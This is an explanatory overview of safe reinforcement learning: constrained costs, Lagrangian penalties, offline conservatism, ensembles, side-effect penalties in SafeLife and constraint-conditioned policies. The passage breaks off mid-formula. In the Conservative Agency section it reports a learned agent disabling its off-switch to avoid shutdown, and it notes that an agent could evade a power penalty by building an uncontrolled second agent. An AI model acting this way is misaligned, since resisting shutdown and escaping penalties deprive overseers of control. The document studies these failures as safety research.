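# Conservative and multi-policy reinforcement learning for safety

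## Policies, penalties and ensembles in reinforcement learning

Conservative and multi-policy reinforcement learning methods are meant to keep a learning agent from doing harm. Reinforcement learning usually trains one agent to score as highly as possible. Conservative methods make the agent hold back where harm is likely, while multi-policy methods train several versions of it, some more cautious than others, and choose among them as the agent acts. Researchers have tried these methods in small simulated worlds, on robots and with language models.

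### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions by scoring the results. At each step the agent observes a state, which for a self-driving car might be the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. It then picks an action, such as braking, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing its job. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish.

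The return is the total reward from some moment onwards. Later rewards usually count for less, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, and the agent gets a higher return by reaching it sooner. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the same policy earns different returns on different runs. The standard goal is therefore to maximise the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

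Many methods also rely on a Q-function. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. When the car approaches an amber light, one Q-value is its expected return if it brakes, and another is its expected return if it carries on through the junction, assuming it follows its usual policy afterwards in both cases. Switching to whichever action has the higher value improves the policy. The agent has to learn these values, typically by fitting a neural network. It moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus γ times the estimated value of its next action. Q-learning, the best-known version, uses the next action with the highest estimate, so the target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state. Because each estimate depends on other estimates, an error in one can spread to others.

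Maximising expected return can still allow rare disasters. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) repeats an example from Heger (1994) that compares two policies. The risky policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but can return as little as 44 + 2γ, while the steady policy always returns 310 + 2γ. A learner that maximises expected return chooses the risky policy because its expected return is one point higher.

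### A limit on expected cost

One response is to count harm separately. The formal name for the set-up of states, actions and rewards is a Markov decision process, provided that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost: a second number at each step, never negative, that counts harm or rule-breaking. Write R for the total reward in an episode and C for the total cost. In the notation of *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the problem is then to

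maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ κ,

where E means the expected value and κ is the cost limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, worked with simulated robots under a limit of 25 in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In their running tasks, for instance, each step above a set speed costs 1. A common way to train for such a limit is to have the agent maximise reward minus λ times cost. The penalty weight λ rises while average cost stays above κ.

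The limit applies to average cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still incur very high costs in rare episodes. Suppose the limit is 25. A steady policy incurs a cost of 10 in every episode. An erratic policy, which is Tetteh and Fleming's example, incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Both average 10 and satisfy the constraint, so a training rule that adjusts λ by average cost treats them alike. A policy with one catastrophe of cost 10,000 in every thousand episodes, and no other cost, also averages 10.

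A trained agent has shown the same pattern. Tetteh and Fleming ran the final policies of five standard algorithms for 100 episodes each. On one navigation task, Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm designed to respect the limit as it learns, had a mean cost of 19, but its worst ten episodes averaged 139. Its return was also low, at 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best algorithms. This was the only clear case of an agent that was safe on average but unsafe in its worst episodes. The other results they tabulated had mean costs of 47 or more, so those agents were unsafe on average too.

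A stricter constraint, used in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026), restricts the probability that an episode's cost exceeds the limit. If that probability may be at most 5%, the steady policy passes and the erratic one fails, because a tenth of its episodes exceed the limit. This constraint ignores how far they exceed it. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes does take this into account, and it is 10 for the steady policy and 100 for the erratic one. The strictest rule is that no step may ever break the constraint. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that many algorithms for the constrained process do not guarantee this. In a chemical process with a maximum temperature, an example from *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), a cost limit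 holds down the average over many episodes but still permits a particular batch to overheat.

The limit also does not protect anyone while the agent is learning. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classifies constrained training as a soft constraint, because the agent can still try every action and can be unsafe early in training.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

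When trial and error is too dangerous, an agent can sometimes learn offline, from a fixed dataset of past steps, without running new experiments. Each step records the state, action, reward and next state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) motivates this approach by noting that a robot cannot crash thousands of times and a hospital cannot try treatments at random.

The difficulty lies in the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The maximum runs over every possible action, including actions that nobody took in that state. The network extrapolates the values of those actions from other cases, so some estimates are too low and others too high, and the maximum tends to select the ones that are too high. The inflated value then enters the target for the previous state, and the policy learns to steer towards an action whose results no one has recorded. An agent that could act in the environment would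 try the action, do badly and lower its estimate, but an agent trained offline cannot make that correction. *SMAC* (2026), a paper on moving agents from offline to online training, describes the same process.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compared the actions in standard datasets with the actions that a learned Q-function rated highest. The recorded actions averaged roughly 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum possible size. The top-rated actions were almost always at the edge of the permitted range, outside the region that the data covered.

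Cost estimates can fail in the same way with the sign reversed. An agent that looks for actions with low predicted cost tends to find those whose cost its network underestimates, and when training offline it cannot discover the mistake.

Most offline methods respond by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions, leaving unrecorded actions out of the target, or deliberately lowering the estimates for unrecorded actions. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimates by adding a term to training that pushes down the Q-values of actions the new policy favours and pushes up those of actions in the data. Another method, which *Reinforcement Learning* also describes, trains several Q-functions and scores each action by their average minus a multiple of their variance, which lowers the scores of actions on which the Q-functions differ widely.

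### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

An ensemble is a group of models with the same purpose. There are two common ways to make its members differ. The first is to repeat training with a new random seed for each member. The seed determines the neural network's initial settings and the order in which it goes through the data, so each run yields a slightly different network. The second is resampling, or bootstrapping. From a dataset of N examples, the designer draws N at random for each member, putting each example back after drawing it. Some examples are drawn more than once and others never, so each member is trained on only about 63% of the distinct examples.

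*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), the paper that popularised the method for neural networks, found random starts and shuffling sufficient, and noted that resampling can hurt because each member learns from less data. *SUNRISE* (2020) used both random starts and resampling for an ensemble of reinforcement-learning agents. According to *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence* (2022), however, members often turn out too alike even with both techniques. One fix adds a different fixed random function to each member's predictions, which is meant to make the members diverge where data are scarce. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that randomness in training accounts for more of the spread in members' predictions than resampling does, which favours omitting resampling. Their experiments covered classification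 (sorting inputs into categories), not control.

Designers want this spread, or disagreement, because it may separate two kinds of uncertainty. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) illustrates both with a car that predicts where other road users will go. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, such as noise in the car's sensors, which more driving data from the same sensors would not remove. The car also predicts the movements of animals crossing the road poorly, because they appear rarely in its training data. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge, which more data could supply.

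Suppose ten networks predict whether a deer at the roadside will step out. If each gives a probability of 50%, they agree completely, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If five give 0% and five give 100%, the average is still 50%, but all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. The standard measure of disagreement for such predictions is the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. It is zero bits in the first case and one bit in the second. For Q-values, which are plain numbers, the variance across the networks measures the disagreement.

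*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more of the same data may never remove epistemic uncertainty. In its example, all the training data comes from a region where the labels are coin flips, but the question is about another region, where the label equals a hidden bit. A million more examples from the first region would leave the answer just as uncertain, while one example from the second would reveal it. Similarly, another year of records from city streets without deer might do little to improve the car's predictions about deer, while a few weeks of records from forest roads might improve them a lot.

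### Three meanings of "conservative", and two of "several policies"

Researchers use the word "conservative" for three different things. It can mean avoiding outcomes that the cost function penalises. A car slows down near a school because a collision there would be heavily penalised, and it arrives later as a result. It can also mean distrusting uncertain estimates, as when the car avoids an unfamiliar shortcut even though it estimates that the shortcut is quicker. This is called pessimism, and it gives conservative Q-learning its name. Finally, it can mean avoiding side effects, which are changes to the surroundings that the task does not require. For example, the car will not leave tyre marks on a lawn to reach an address, even if nobody included lawns in the cost function.

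An agent can be conservative in one sense but not in others. Conservative Q-learning trained on a reckless driver's records, with a reward for speed alone, will tend to keep the car close to reckless driving, because that is what the data cover. To reduce harm, the agent must be pessimistic about cost, acting on a high estimate of it where knowledge is poor. Even then, it avoids only the harms included in the cost function. "Conservatism" without a qualifier means giving up expected reward to lower the chance of harm.

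"Several policies" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a policy set or an ensemble. A policy set contains policies for the same task that the designer deliberately trained with different penalty weights or cost limits. At an amber light, a policy with a penalty weight λ of zero might drive on and one with a high λ might brake. They could still differ there with unlimited data, because each balances speed and safety differently. The members of an ensemble share a single objective and differ only because of randomness in training, so enough relevant data should make them agree. Disagreement within an ensemble may therefore indicate missing knowledge, while disagreement within a policy set shows that the chosen level of caution affects the decision at that moment. Some systems use both, with an ensemble of Q-functions for each policy in the set.

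Researchers have combined policies, penalties and ensembles in five main ways. The simplest is to train a single policy on reward minus λ times cost, which fixes the degree of caution before the agent acts. A second is to train a set of policies and add a selector, a rule that decides at each step or each episode whether a bold or a cautious policy acts. Others let an ordinary task policy run but add a fallback policy that they trust to be safe and that can take over. In one version, described by Krasowski and colleagues, a failsafe controller replaces any action that a checker cannot verify as safe. With an ensemble, the agent can choose the action whose worst estimate across the members is best, or act only where the members agree. Finally, the agent can abstain when the members disagree, either by stopping or by passing the decision to someone else.

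## One policy trained with one safety penalty

The main advantage of training a single policy with a penalty is that it is simple. The agent needs no selector to choose between policies as it acts, so there is no risk of selecting the wrong one. The designer has only one network to train, test and run. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm works, because a penalised reward is still a reward. However, the designer must decide what to penalise and how heavily.

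### Letting training set the penalty weight

The usual way to train for a cost limit κ, with a λ that changes as training goes on, is called a Lagrangian method. With R and C again standing for an episode's total reward and cost, the policy learns to

maximise E[R] − λ(E[C] − κ).

For any fixed λ the term λκ is a constant, so this is the same as maximising reward minus λ times cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ by the rule

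λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[C] − κ)),

where η is a small step size. Suppose κ is 25, η is 0.01 and the policy's average cost is 65. Then λ rises by 0.4, and the next round of training punishes cost more heavily. If average cost later drops to 15, λ falls by 0.1. The maximum stops λ from going below zero, where it would reward harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a learned price of breaking the limit.

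The method can remove most of the cost, but it can also lower reward. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a collection of simulated robot tasks, includes tasks with a speed limit. On those tasks, adding the Lagrangian rule to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, cut cost by 98% and reward by 45%.

The penalty weight λ also tends to overshoot. It keeps rising while cost exceeds the limit κ, so it peaks just as cost comes down to κ. The policy then becomes more cautious than it needs to be, λ drifts down, and cost climbs back over the limit. Because λ may be too low at any point in training, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) warned against the method where safety matters during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed a remedy from control engineering.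 Their rule sets λ from the current excess over the limit, the accumulated excess and the speed at which cost is rising, whereas the plain rule uses only the accumulated excess. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, and reports less oscillation in simulation.

Updating the penalty with a better controller does not always improve the agent. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) compared the plain rule with the PID rule on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with ten agents trained in each condition. At a cost limit of 10, the plain rule kept average cost within the limit on all four navigation tasks, while the PID rule did so on only one. At a limit of 25, the PID rule succeeded on three of these tasks and the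 plain rule on one, although the plain rule exceeded the limit by less than 2 on the other three. The PID settings were the same throughout, so more tuning might have improved its results. A designer would still have to check the update rule at the limit the agent will face.

A single λ also applies the same penalty weight in every state. Some methods train a second network to give each state its own λ, which should allow heavy penalties near a hazard and light ones elsewhere. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes the oscillation worse. The network spreads penalties to safe states close to hazards, and as the policy changes it can lose the penalty it had learned for states that are still dangerous. The paper's version adds a term that takes effect as soon as a violation occurs, before λ has adjusted.

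### What to penalise when nobody has listed the harms

Lagrangian methods require the designer to specify what counts as harm. Partnership on AI's *Introducing SafeLife* gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which should not step on the cat, rob the grocer or crash the stock market to lower the price of beans. No designer could list every such harm. An alternative is to penalise side effects in general, which requires a baseline state of the world and a measure of how far the agent has moved the world from it.

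Every obvious baseline for a side-effect penalty has a fault. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of such proposals, points out that penalizing departures from the starting state gives the agent a reason to stop changes that have nothing to do with it. Comparing with the world as it would be if the agent had never acted avoids this problem, but can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counts as a side effect, and the robot puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward. The paper instead compares each action with doing nothing at that same step. This baseline can also fail, because doing nothing is sometimes dangerous. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and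 Eckersley, 2019) gives the example of an agent driving a car, for which doing nothing means taking its hands off the wheel.

The measure is just as awkward. If it counts displaced matter, then nudging the Earth's orbit is a far larger effect than killing everyone on Earth, an argument that Naiff and Goel repeat from earlier work. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method in *Conservative Agency*, measures the change in what the agent could go on to achieve. The designer picks n auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function, and the agent learns a Q-function for each of them. In the later and simpler form of the method, the agent trains on

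R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where R is the ordinary reward, the sum runs over the n goals, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and if a robot does nothing it could expect returns of 10 and 6 on them. If it smashes a vase, the figures become 2 and 6. The average change is 4, so with λ at 0.5 the robot loses 2 points, and smashing the vase is not worth it to finish a job that pays 1.

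The auxiliary goals can be unrelated to what the designer cares about. Broken equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue random goals will often also protect its ability to pursue the goals the designer cares about. *Conservative Agency* found that five random goals were enough for this in small gridworlds.

The formula uses an absolute value so that it penalizes gains in the agent's ability to achieve its goals as well as losses. Disabling its off-switch is such a gain, because the agent can then achieve more than it could if switched off. The paper tested this with a switch that the agent had to disable within two steps to avoid being shut down. A version of AUP that had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead did not disable the switch, and it also passed the four other tests. The version that learned without a model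 disabled it. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so the two Q-values barely differ. With an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the paper's discount factor of 0.996, they are 250 and 249. The penalty is therefore 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with being shut down.

The penalty also has a loophole that no choice of λ closes. It covers only the agent's own abilities, and Naiff and Goel note that an agent could avoid a penalty on gaining power by building a second agent that it does not control.

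### How the penalties did in SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley released SafeLife, a much harder test than the gridworlds, in 2019. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid creating and destroying cells. It earns reward for building patterns on marked squares or for removing red cells, and then heads for an exit. Fragile green patterns lie in the way. Damaging them does not affect the reward, so the damage is a side effect in the strict sense. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing random yellow cells whatever the agent does.

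The program scores side effects by running the level for another 1,000 steps after the agent finishes, running a copy in which the agent never acted, and comparing where the cells of each colour tend to be. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh) gives an example with seven green cells. The agent puts a new cell next to a stable pattern, the pattern collapses, and the score is 4/7, or 0.57. An agent that leaves every green cell alone scores zero.

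Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with PPO and a deliberately crude penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state, apart from the agent's own cell and its goals. The table gives their results for removing red cells. Episodes end after 1,000 steps, and random variation produces a yellow score of about 0.1 even if the agent touches nothing.

| Penalty weight λ | Static levels: share of task done | Static levels: green damage | Levels with spawners: share of task done | Levels with spawners: green damage | Levels with spawners: yellow damage |
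|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On static levels, a penalty with λ = 1.0 removed about 30% of the green damage with a small loss in task success, but the average episode lengthened from 69 steps to 153. In the harder task of building patterns, a λ of 1.5 cut green damage from 0.35 to 0.13, but the agents completed only 26% of the task, down from 48%, and typically ran out of time. Partnership on AI describes one such agent that wandered the board looking for a safe place to build and never found one.

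The penalty backfired when spawners were present. New yellow cells count as departures from the starting state, so the agent had a reason to prevent them. With λ at 0.5, the agent destroyed the spawners, and yellow damage rose from the level of random variation to 0.91. With λ at 1.5, its safety scores were excellent because it did almost nothing. On a third task, where the agent only had to find the exit, a λ of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage to green patterns.

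Tuning the penalty weight λ more finely does not necessarily help. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports a set of SafeLife sweeps published by Weights & Biases, which makes experiment-tracking software. When the task was removing red cells, the exact weight hardly mattered until λ reached about 0.35, where task success collapsed. Side effects fell to near zero only at higher values, and no value in between gave an agent that was both useful and safe. When the task was building patterns on levels with spawners, every agent in the sweep had a negative combined score, so each did worse than an agent that never moves.

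In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested whether a better measure of side effects would achieve what tuning could not. SafeLife has billions of states, too many for the random goals used in the gridworld work, so they used a single, automatically generated auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning the matching Q-function and 3.9 million training on the penalised reward, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. They compared this agent with two that had no penalty (PPO and deep Q-learning), an AUP agent whose auxiliary reward was a random projection of the screen, and an agent that was penalised for any departure from the starting state.

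The AUP agent did best on pattern-building levels with spawners, where the starting-state penalty had done worst. It earned 111% of the reward of unpenalised PPO with 39% of the side effects, while the agent with the starting-state penalty usually earned nothing. On the easiest building task, the AUP agent caused 28% of PPO's side effects and earned slightly more reward. Its gains were smaller elsewhere. It removed only a quarter of the side effects when the task was to clear red cells, and on static levels crowded with green patterns it caused 63% of PPO's side effects and earned less reward. On both of those tasks, the starting-state penalty produced safer agents that earned less, which makes sense because nothing in a static level changes unless the agent changes it.

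These results come from the levels on which the agents had trained, usually eight at a time. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but even the worst AUP setting had fewer than PPO. AUP also remained sensitive to the penalty weight λ. When Turner and colleagues raised its final value to 0.5, the agent became more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving. Under AUP, an agent can always avoid the penalty by doing nothing. They explain that increasing λ slowly gives the agent time to learn the task first and then find a way to do it with fewer side effects.

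### A second agent that supplies the penalty

Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning moves the penalty from the state of the world to the agent's choices. Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, trained one agent on the task and another, the safe agent, purely to keep SafeLife's side-effect measure low. The task agent minimised

task loss + β × distance between the two agents' action probabilities,

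where β plays the part of the penalty weight. If the task agent strongly favours destroying a cell and the safe agent would almost never do so, the distance is large and the task agent pays for it. Only the task agent acts once training is over, so the result is still a single policy.

Because the safe agent is trained without reference to the task, a designer can train it once and reuse it to restrain agents with other jobs. Miret and colleagues trained safe agents on static levels, then used them without further training on different tasks, including some on levels that change by themselves. On the static tasks, the results roughly matched those of safe agents trained from scratch and those of an ordinary reward penalty. The clearest difference came when the task was to remove cells on changing levels. The agent with the ordinary penalty stayed safe by doing very little and failed the task,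 while all the SARL agents learned it.

That comparison is probably biased in SARL's favor. The ordinary penalty had a weight of 0.3 on every task, not far below the value at which agents gave up in the Weights & Biases sweep of a similar task. A lower weight might have done better. The published runs are also the ones that Miret and colleagues judged to strike the best balance. The safe agent learned from SafeLife's own measure of side effects, so SARL still needs a definition of a side effect.

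### One policy that takes the cost limit as an input

A fixed degree of caution will not suit every situation. A car should probably have different safety limits on an empty motorway and in a crowded city, which is an argument for training several policies. A single policy could instead take the limit, κ, as an input and choose actions based on both κ and the state. Its operator could then change κ without retraining.

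Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for some constrained problems no fixed set of reward weights will produce the right policy. Their example is a patrol with a base and two regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much as possible at the base. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. Suppose a step at the base is worth 1 and a step in each region is worth that region's weight. If the weights differ, the agent never visits the region worth less. If they are equal and above 1, it stays in one region forever. If they are equal and below 1, it returns to the base every other step, which leaves too little time for the regions. If both are exactly 1, every patrol scores the same, so training cannot favor one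 that meets the time requirements.

The remedy is to train one policy that takes the weights as inputs and to keep adjusting the weights while it acts. When the agent neglects a region, that region's weight rises until going there is the best choice. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that under standard assumptions, including bounded rewards and at least one policy that exceeds every requirement, the agent's long-run behaviour satisfies the constraints with probability one. Its average reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size for the weights and B bounds how far any single reward can be from its target. The guarantee covers long-run averages, so the agent can still fall short of the requirements for a while.

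Constraint-conditioned policy optimization (CCPO) applies the idea to cost limits. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gathered experience with policies trained at limits of 20, 40 and 60. They then learned Q-functions of the form

Q(s, a | κ) = ψ(s, a) · z(κ),

where ψ depends only on the state and action and z only on the limit. This lets the method estimate reward and cost at a limit of 30, say, although no agent has ever run at 30. For each of many limits it works out the λ that keeps estimated cost within κ, and favours actions with a high value of Q_reward − λQ_cost. Finally, a single network learns to reproduce those choices when given the limit. Yao and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the cost can exceed an unseen limit, and the bound shrinks as the number of training limits grows. It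 assumes that the Q-functions really do split in this way and that z is close to a polynomial in κ.

They tested the policy on simulated robots at thirteen cost limits from 10 to 70. One baseline simply added κ to the inputs of a standard Lagrangian method. Others blended two policies, each trained at a single limit. For a limit of 30, for example, the blend gives equal weight to the policies trained at 20 and 40. In the table, excess is the average amount by which cost exceeded the limit, counting episodes within the limit as zero. PPO and TRPO are the algorithms used to train the blended policies.

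| Task | CCPO: reward / excess | κ added to a standard method (SAC): reward / excess | Blend of two PPO policies: reward / excess | Blend of two TRPO policies: reward / excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 711 / 0.6 | 774 / 5.3 | 638 / 3.1 | 699 / 4.5 |
| Car, circling | 406 / 1.6 | 332 / 12.2 | 440 / 9.1 | 461 / 7.8 |
| Drone, circling | 631 / 0.3 | 694 / 13.2 | 393 / 0.5 | 381 / 6.6 |
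| Drone, running | 459 / 0.2 | 356 / 8.7 | 399 / 9.5 | 462 / 48.0 |
| Ant, running | 661 / 3.1 | 616 / 8.5 | 636 / 5.2 | 630 / 0.2 |

CCPO stayed closest to the limit on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, a four-legged robot called the ant, the TRPO blend was safer and earned only 5% less reward. Simply adding κ to the inputs left an average excess cost of at least 5 on every task. Yao and colleagues also gave the TRPO blend six training limits to choose from, twice as many as CCPO had. Its excess cost still averaged 12.5 over four tasks, excluding the ant, compared with 0.7 for CCPO.

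The result is stronger evidence against blending policies' actions than against keeping several policies. Averaging a drone's bold manoeuvre with its cautious one may produce a manoeuvre that neither policy would choose. A selector, as in constraint-adaptive policy switching, avoids this by using one policy's action unchanged, but CCPO was not compared with a selector.

More recent work has kept the adjustable limit and changed how the agent uses it. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) gives the policy its remaining budget, κ minus the cost so far, and rules out any action that would leave too little to finish safely. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates whole plans, using the limit to decide which are admissible and the reward only to rank those. Both separate the limit from the reward instead of trading one against the other through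 λ. *CORMA* (2026) gives a reason for this separation, based on tests with several limits at once, in combinations absent from training. A single network that took the limits as inputs still earned high returns but favoured reward and could not reliably stay within all the limits. The paper's own system, which uses a separate expert for each constraint and a router to combine them, did better.

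## Several policies with different penalties, chosen among at each step

A policy that takes the cost limit as an input has to fit every level of caution into one network. The alternative is to train several policies with different penalties and have a selector choose which one acts at each step. Each policy can then specialise, but the selector relies on imperfect estimates of which policies are safe enough at that moment, so it can choose an unsafe one.

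### Learning the compromises before choosing one

The theory of such sets of policies comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning. The agent receives several rewards at each step, for example one for speed and one for saving energy, and a cost can be treated as a negative reward. A policy's performance is then a list of expected returns, one for each objective, and usually no policy is best on every objective. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto optimal. The Pareto optimal policies form the Pareto set, and their lists of returns form the Pareto front.

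Suppose a delivery robot has four policies.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 20 | 9 |
| Middle | 14 | 5 |
| Clumsy | 12 | 7 |
| Cautious | 6 | 1 |

The middle policy dominates the clumsy one because it has higher reward and lower cost. The other three are on the Pareto front, since switching from one of them to another with higher reward also raises the cost.

*Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods by when the user has to choose. Single-policy methods need the user's preference before training, combine the objectives into one weighted sum, and return one policy. Multi-policy methods approximate the whole Pareto front, most often by running a single-policy method repeatedly with different weights, and let the user choose afterwards. For the delivery robot, reward minus λ times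 cost is highest for the bold policy when λ is below 1.5, for the cautious policy when λ is above 2, and for the middle policy only in between. A designer who tried λ = 0, 1, 3 and 5 would therefore miss the middle policy.

Weighted sums can also miss a Pareto optimal policy. If the middle policy earned 12 instead of 14, no other policy would dominate it, yet at every λ the bold or the cautious policy would score higher. This matters less if the robot can choose between policies at random. Tossing a coin before each episode to pick the bold or the cautious policy gives an average reward of 13 at an average cost of 5. That is better than 12 at the same cost, but half of the episodes would cost 9.

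Repeated training is slow and yields only one compromise per run. Liu and colleagues instead trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The user enters a preference, and the hypernetwork produces a matching policy network. In their tests on a navigation task and simulated robots, this covered the front more densely than earlier methods. Constraint-conditioned policy optimization, by contrast, feeds the cost limit to one fixed network.

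A policy on the Pareto front can still be unsafe. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if safety is just another objective, whether a policy keeps within a limit depends on the weight the user gives safety. They therefore treat cost as a constraint and look for the safe Pareto front, which contains the best compromises among safe policies. This front can include policies that are missing from the ordinary one, so it can't be found by deleting the unsafe policies from the ordinary front. Suppose a robot has a safe policy that scores 8 for speed and 5 for energy, and an unsafe policy that scores 9 and 6. The unsafe policy dominates the safe one, so the safe one never appears on the ordinary front. Deleting the unsafe policy may then leave the front empty, even though a good safe policy exists.

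Li and colleagues' algorithm learns with optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. They proved that, with high probability, every policy it runs while learning satisfies the constraints on expected cost, and that the returned policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T episodes. A second version explores before anyone has stated a preference and can then use the stored data to compute a safe policy for any preference. Both versions apply to finite sets of states and actions, and both require the designer to know a strictly safe policy and its costs in advance. Without that knowledge, the algorithm has to find a safe policy first and breaks the constraints by a bounded total amount during the search.

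### A floor under every objective

Offline learning permits a more modest guarantee, which is that the new policy will not do much worse than the old one on any objective. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, start from the baseline policy π_b that produced the dataset. In one of their two test problems, the dataset recorded how intensive-care patients with sepsis received fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. They require that

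P(J_k(π) − J_k(π_b) > −ζ for every objective k) > 1 − δ,

where J_k is the expected return on objective k, ζ is the loss the user will tolerate and δ is the tolerated chance of a larger one.

The method meets this requirement by restricting the new policy in each state. The policy may depart from the baseline only where the data are good enough:

Σ |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| e(s, a) ≤ ρ,

where the sum runs over the actions, e(s, a) bounds the error in what the data show about action a, and ρ is an allowance that the user sets. With ρ at 0.1 and e at 0.5 for every action, the new policy can move at most 0.1 of probability from one action to another. If more data bring e down to 0.05, it can change completely. The new policy must also have an estimated advantage of at least zero over the baseline on each objective separately. Checking only the weighted sum would not be enough, because a gain of 10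 in speed could hide a loss of 4 in safety.

Satija and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss on any objective is at most ρv_max/(1 − γ), where v_max is the largest possible value. Adding objectives barely loosens the error bounds, but a longer horizon makes the guarantee much looser. With ρ at 0.01, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the limit on the loss from a tenth of v_max to all of v_max.

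The guarantee also depends on the baseline, so if the recorded treatment harmed many patients, the new policy may harm about as many. The method takes the user's preference in advance and returns one policy. A designer could build a set of policies by running it with several preferences, and every policy in the set would have the same guarantee.

### Constraint-adaptive policy switching

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) combines a set of policies with a selector for cases where the cost limit may change after training. Its example is a crop-spraying drone whose reward is the area it covers and whose cost is the battery power it uses. The acceptable cost depends on the battery's charge that day.

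Constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS) first learns two Q-functions from a fixed dataset. Q^r(s, a) estimates the future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then maximizes reward alone. Q^c(s, a) estimates the future cost if the agent takes action a in state s and then minimizes cost alone. Any standard offline algorithm can learn both by running once with the rewards and once with the costs.

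The method then extracts K policies from these two functions. One maximises Q^r and ignores cost, one minimises Q^c and ignores reward, and any others favour actions with a high value of

Q^r − λ_k Q^c,

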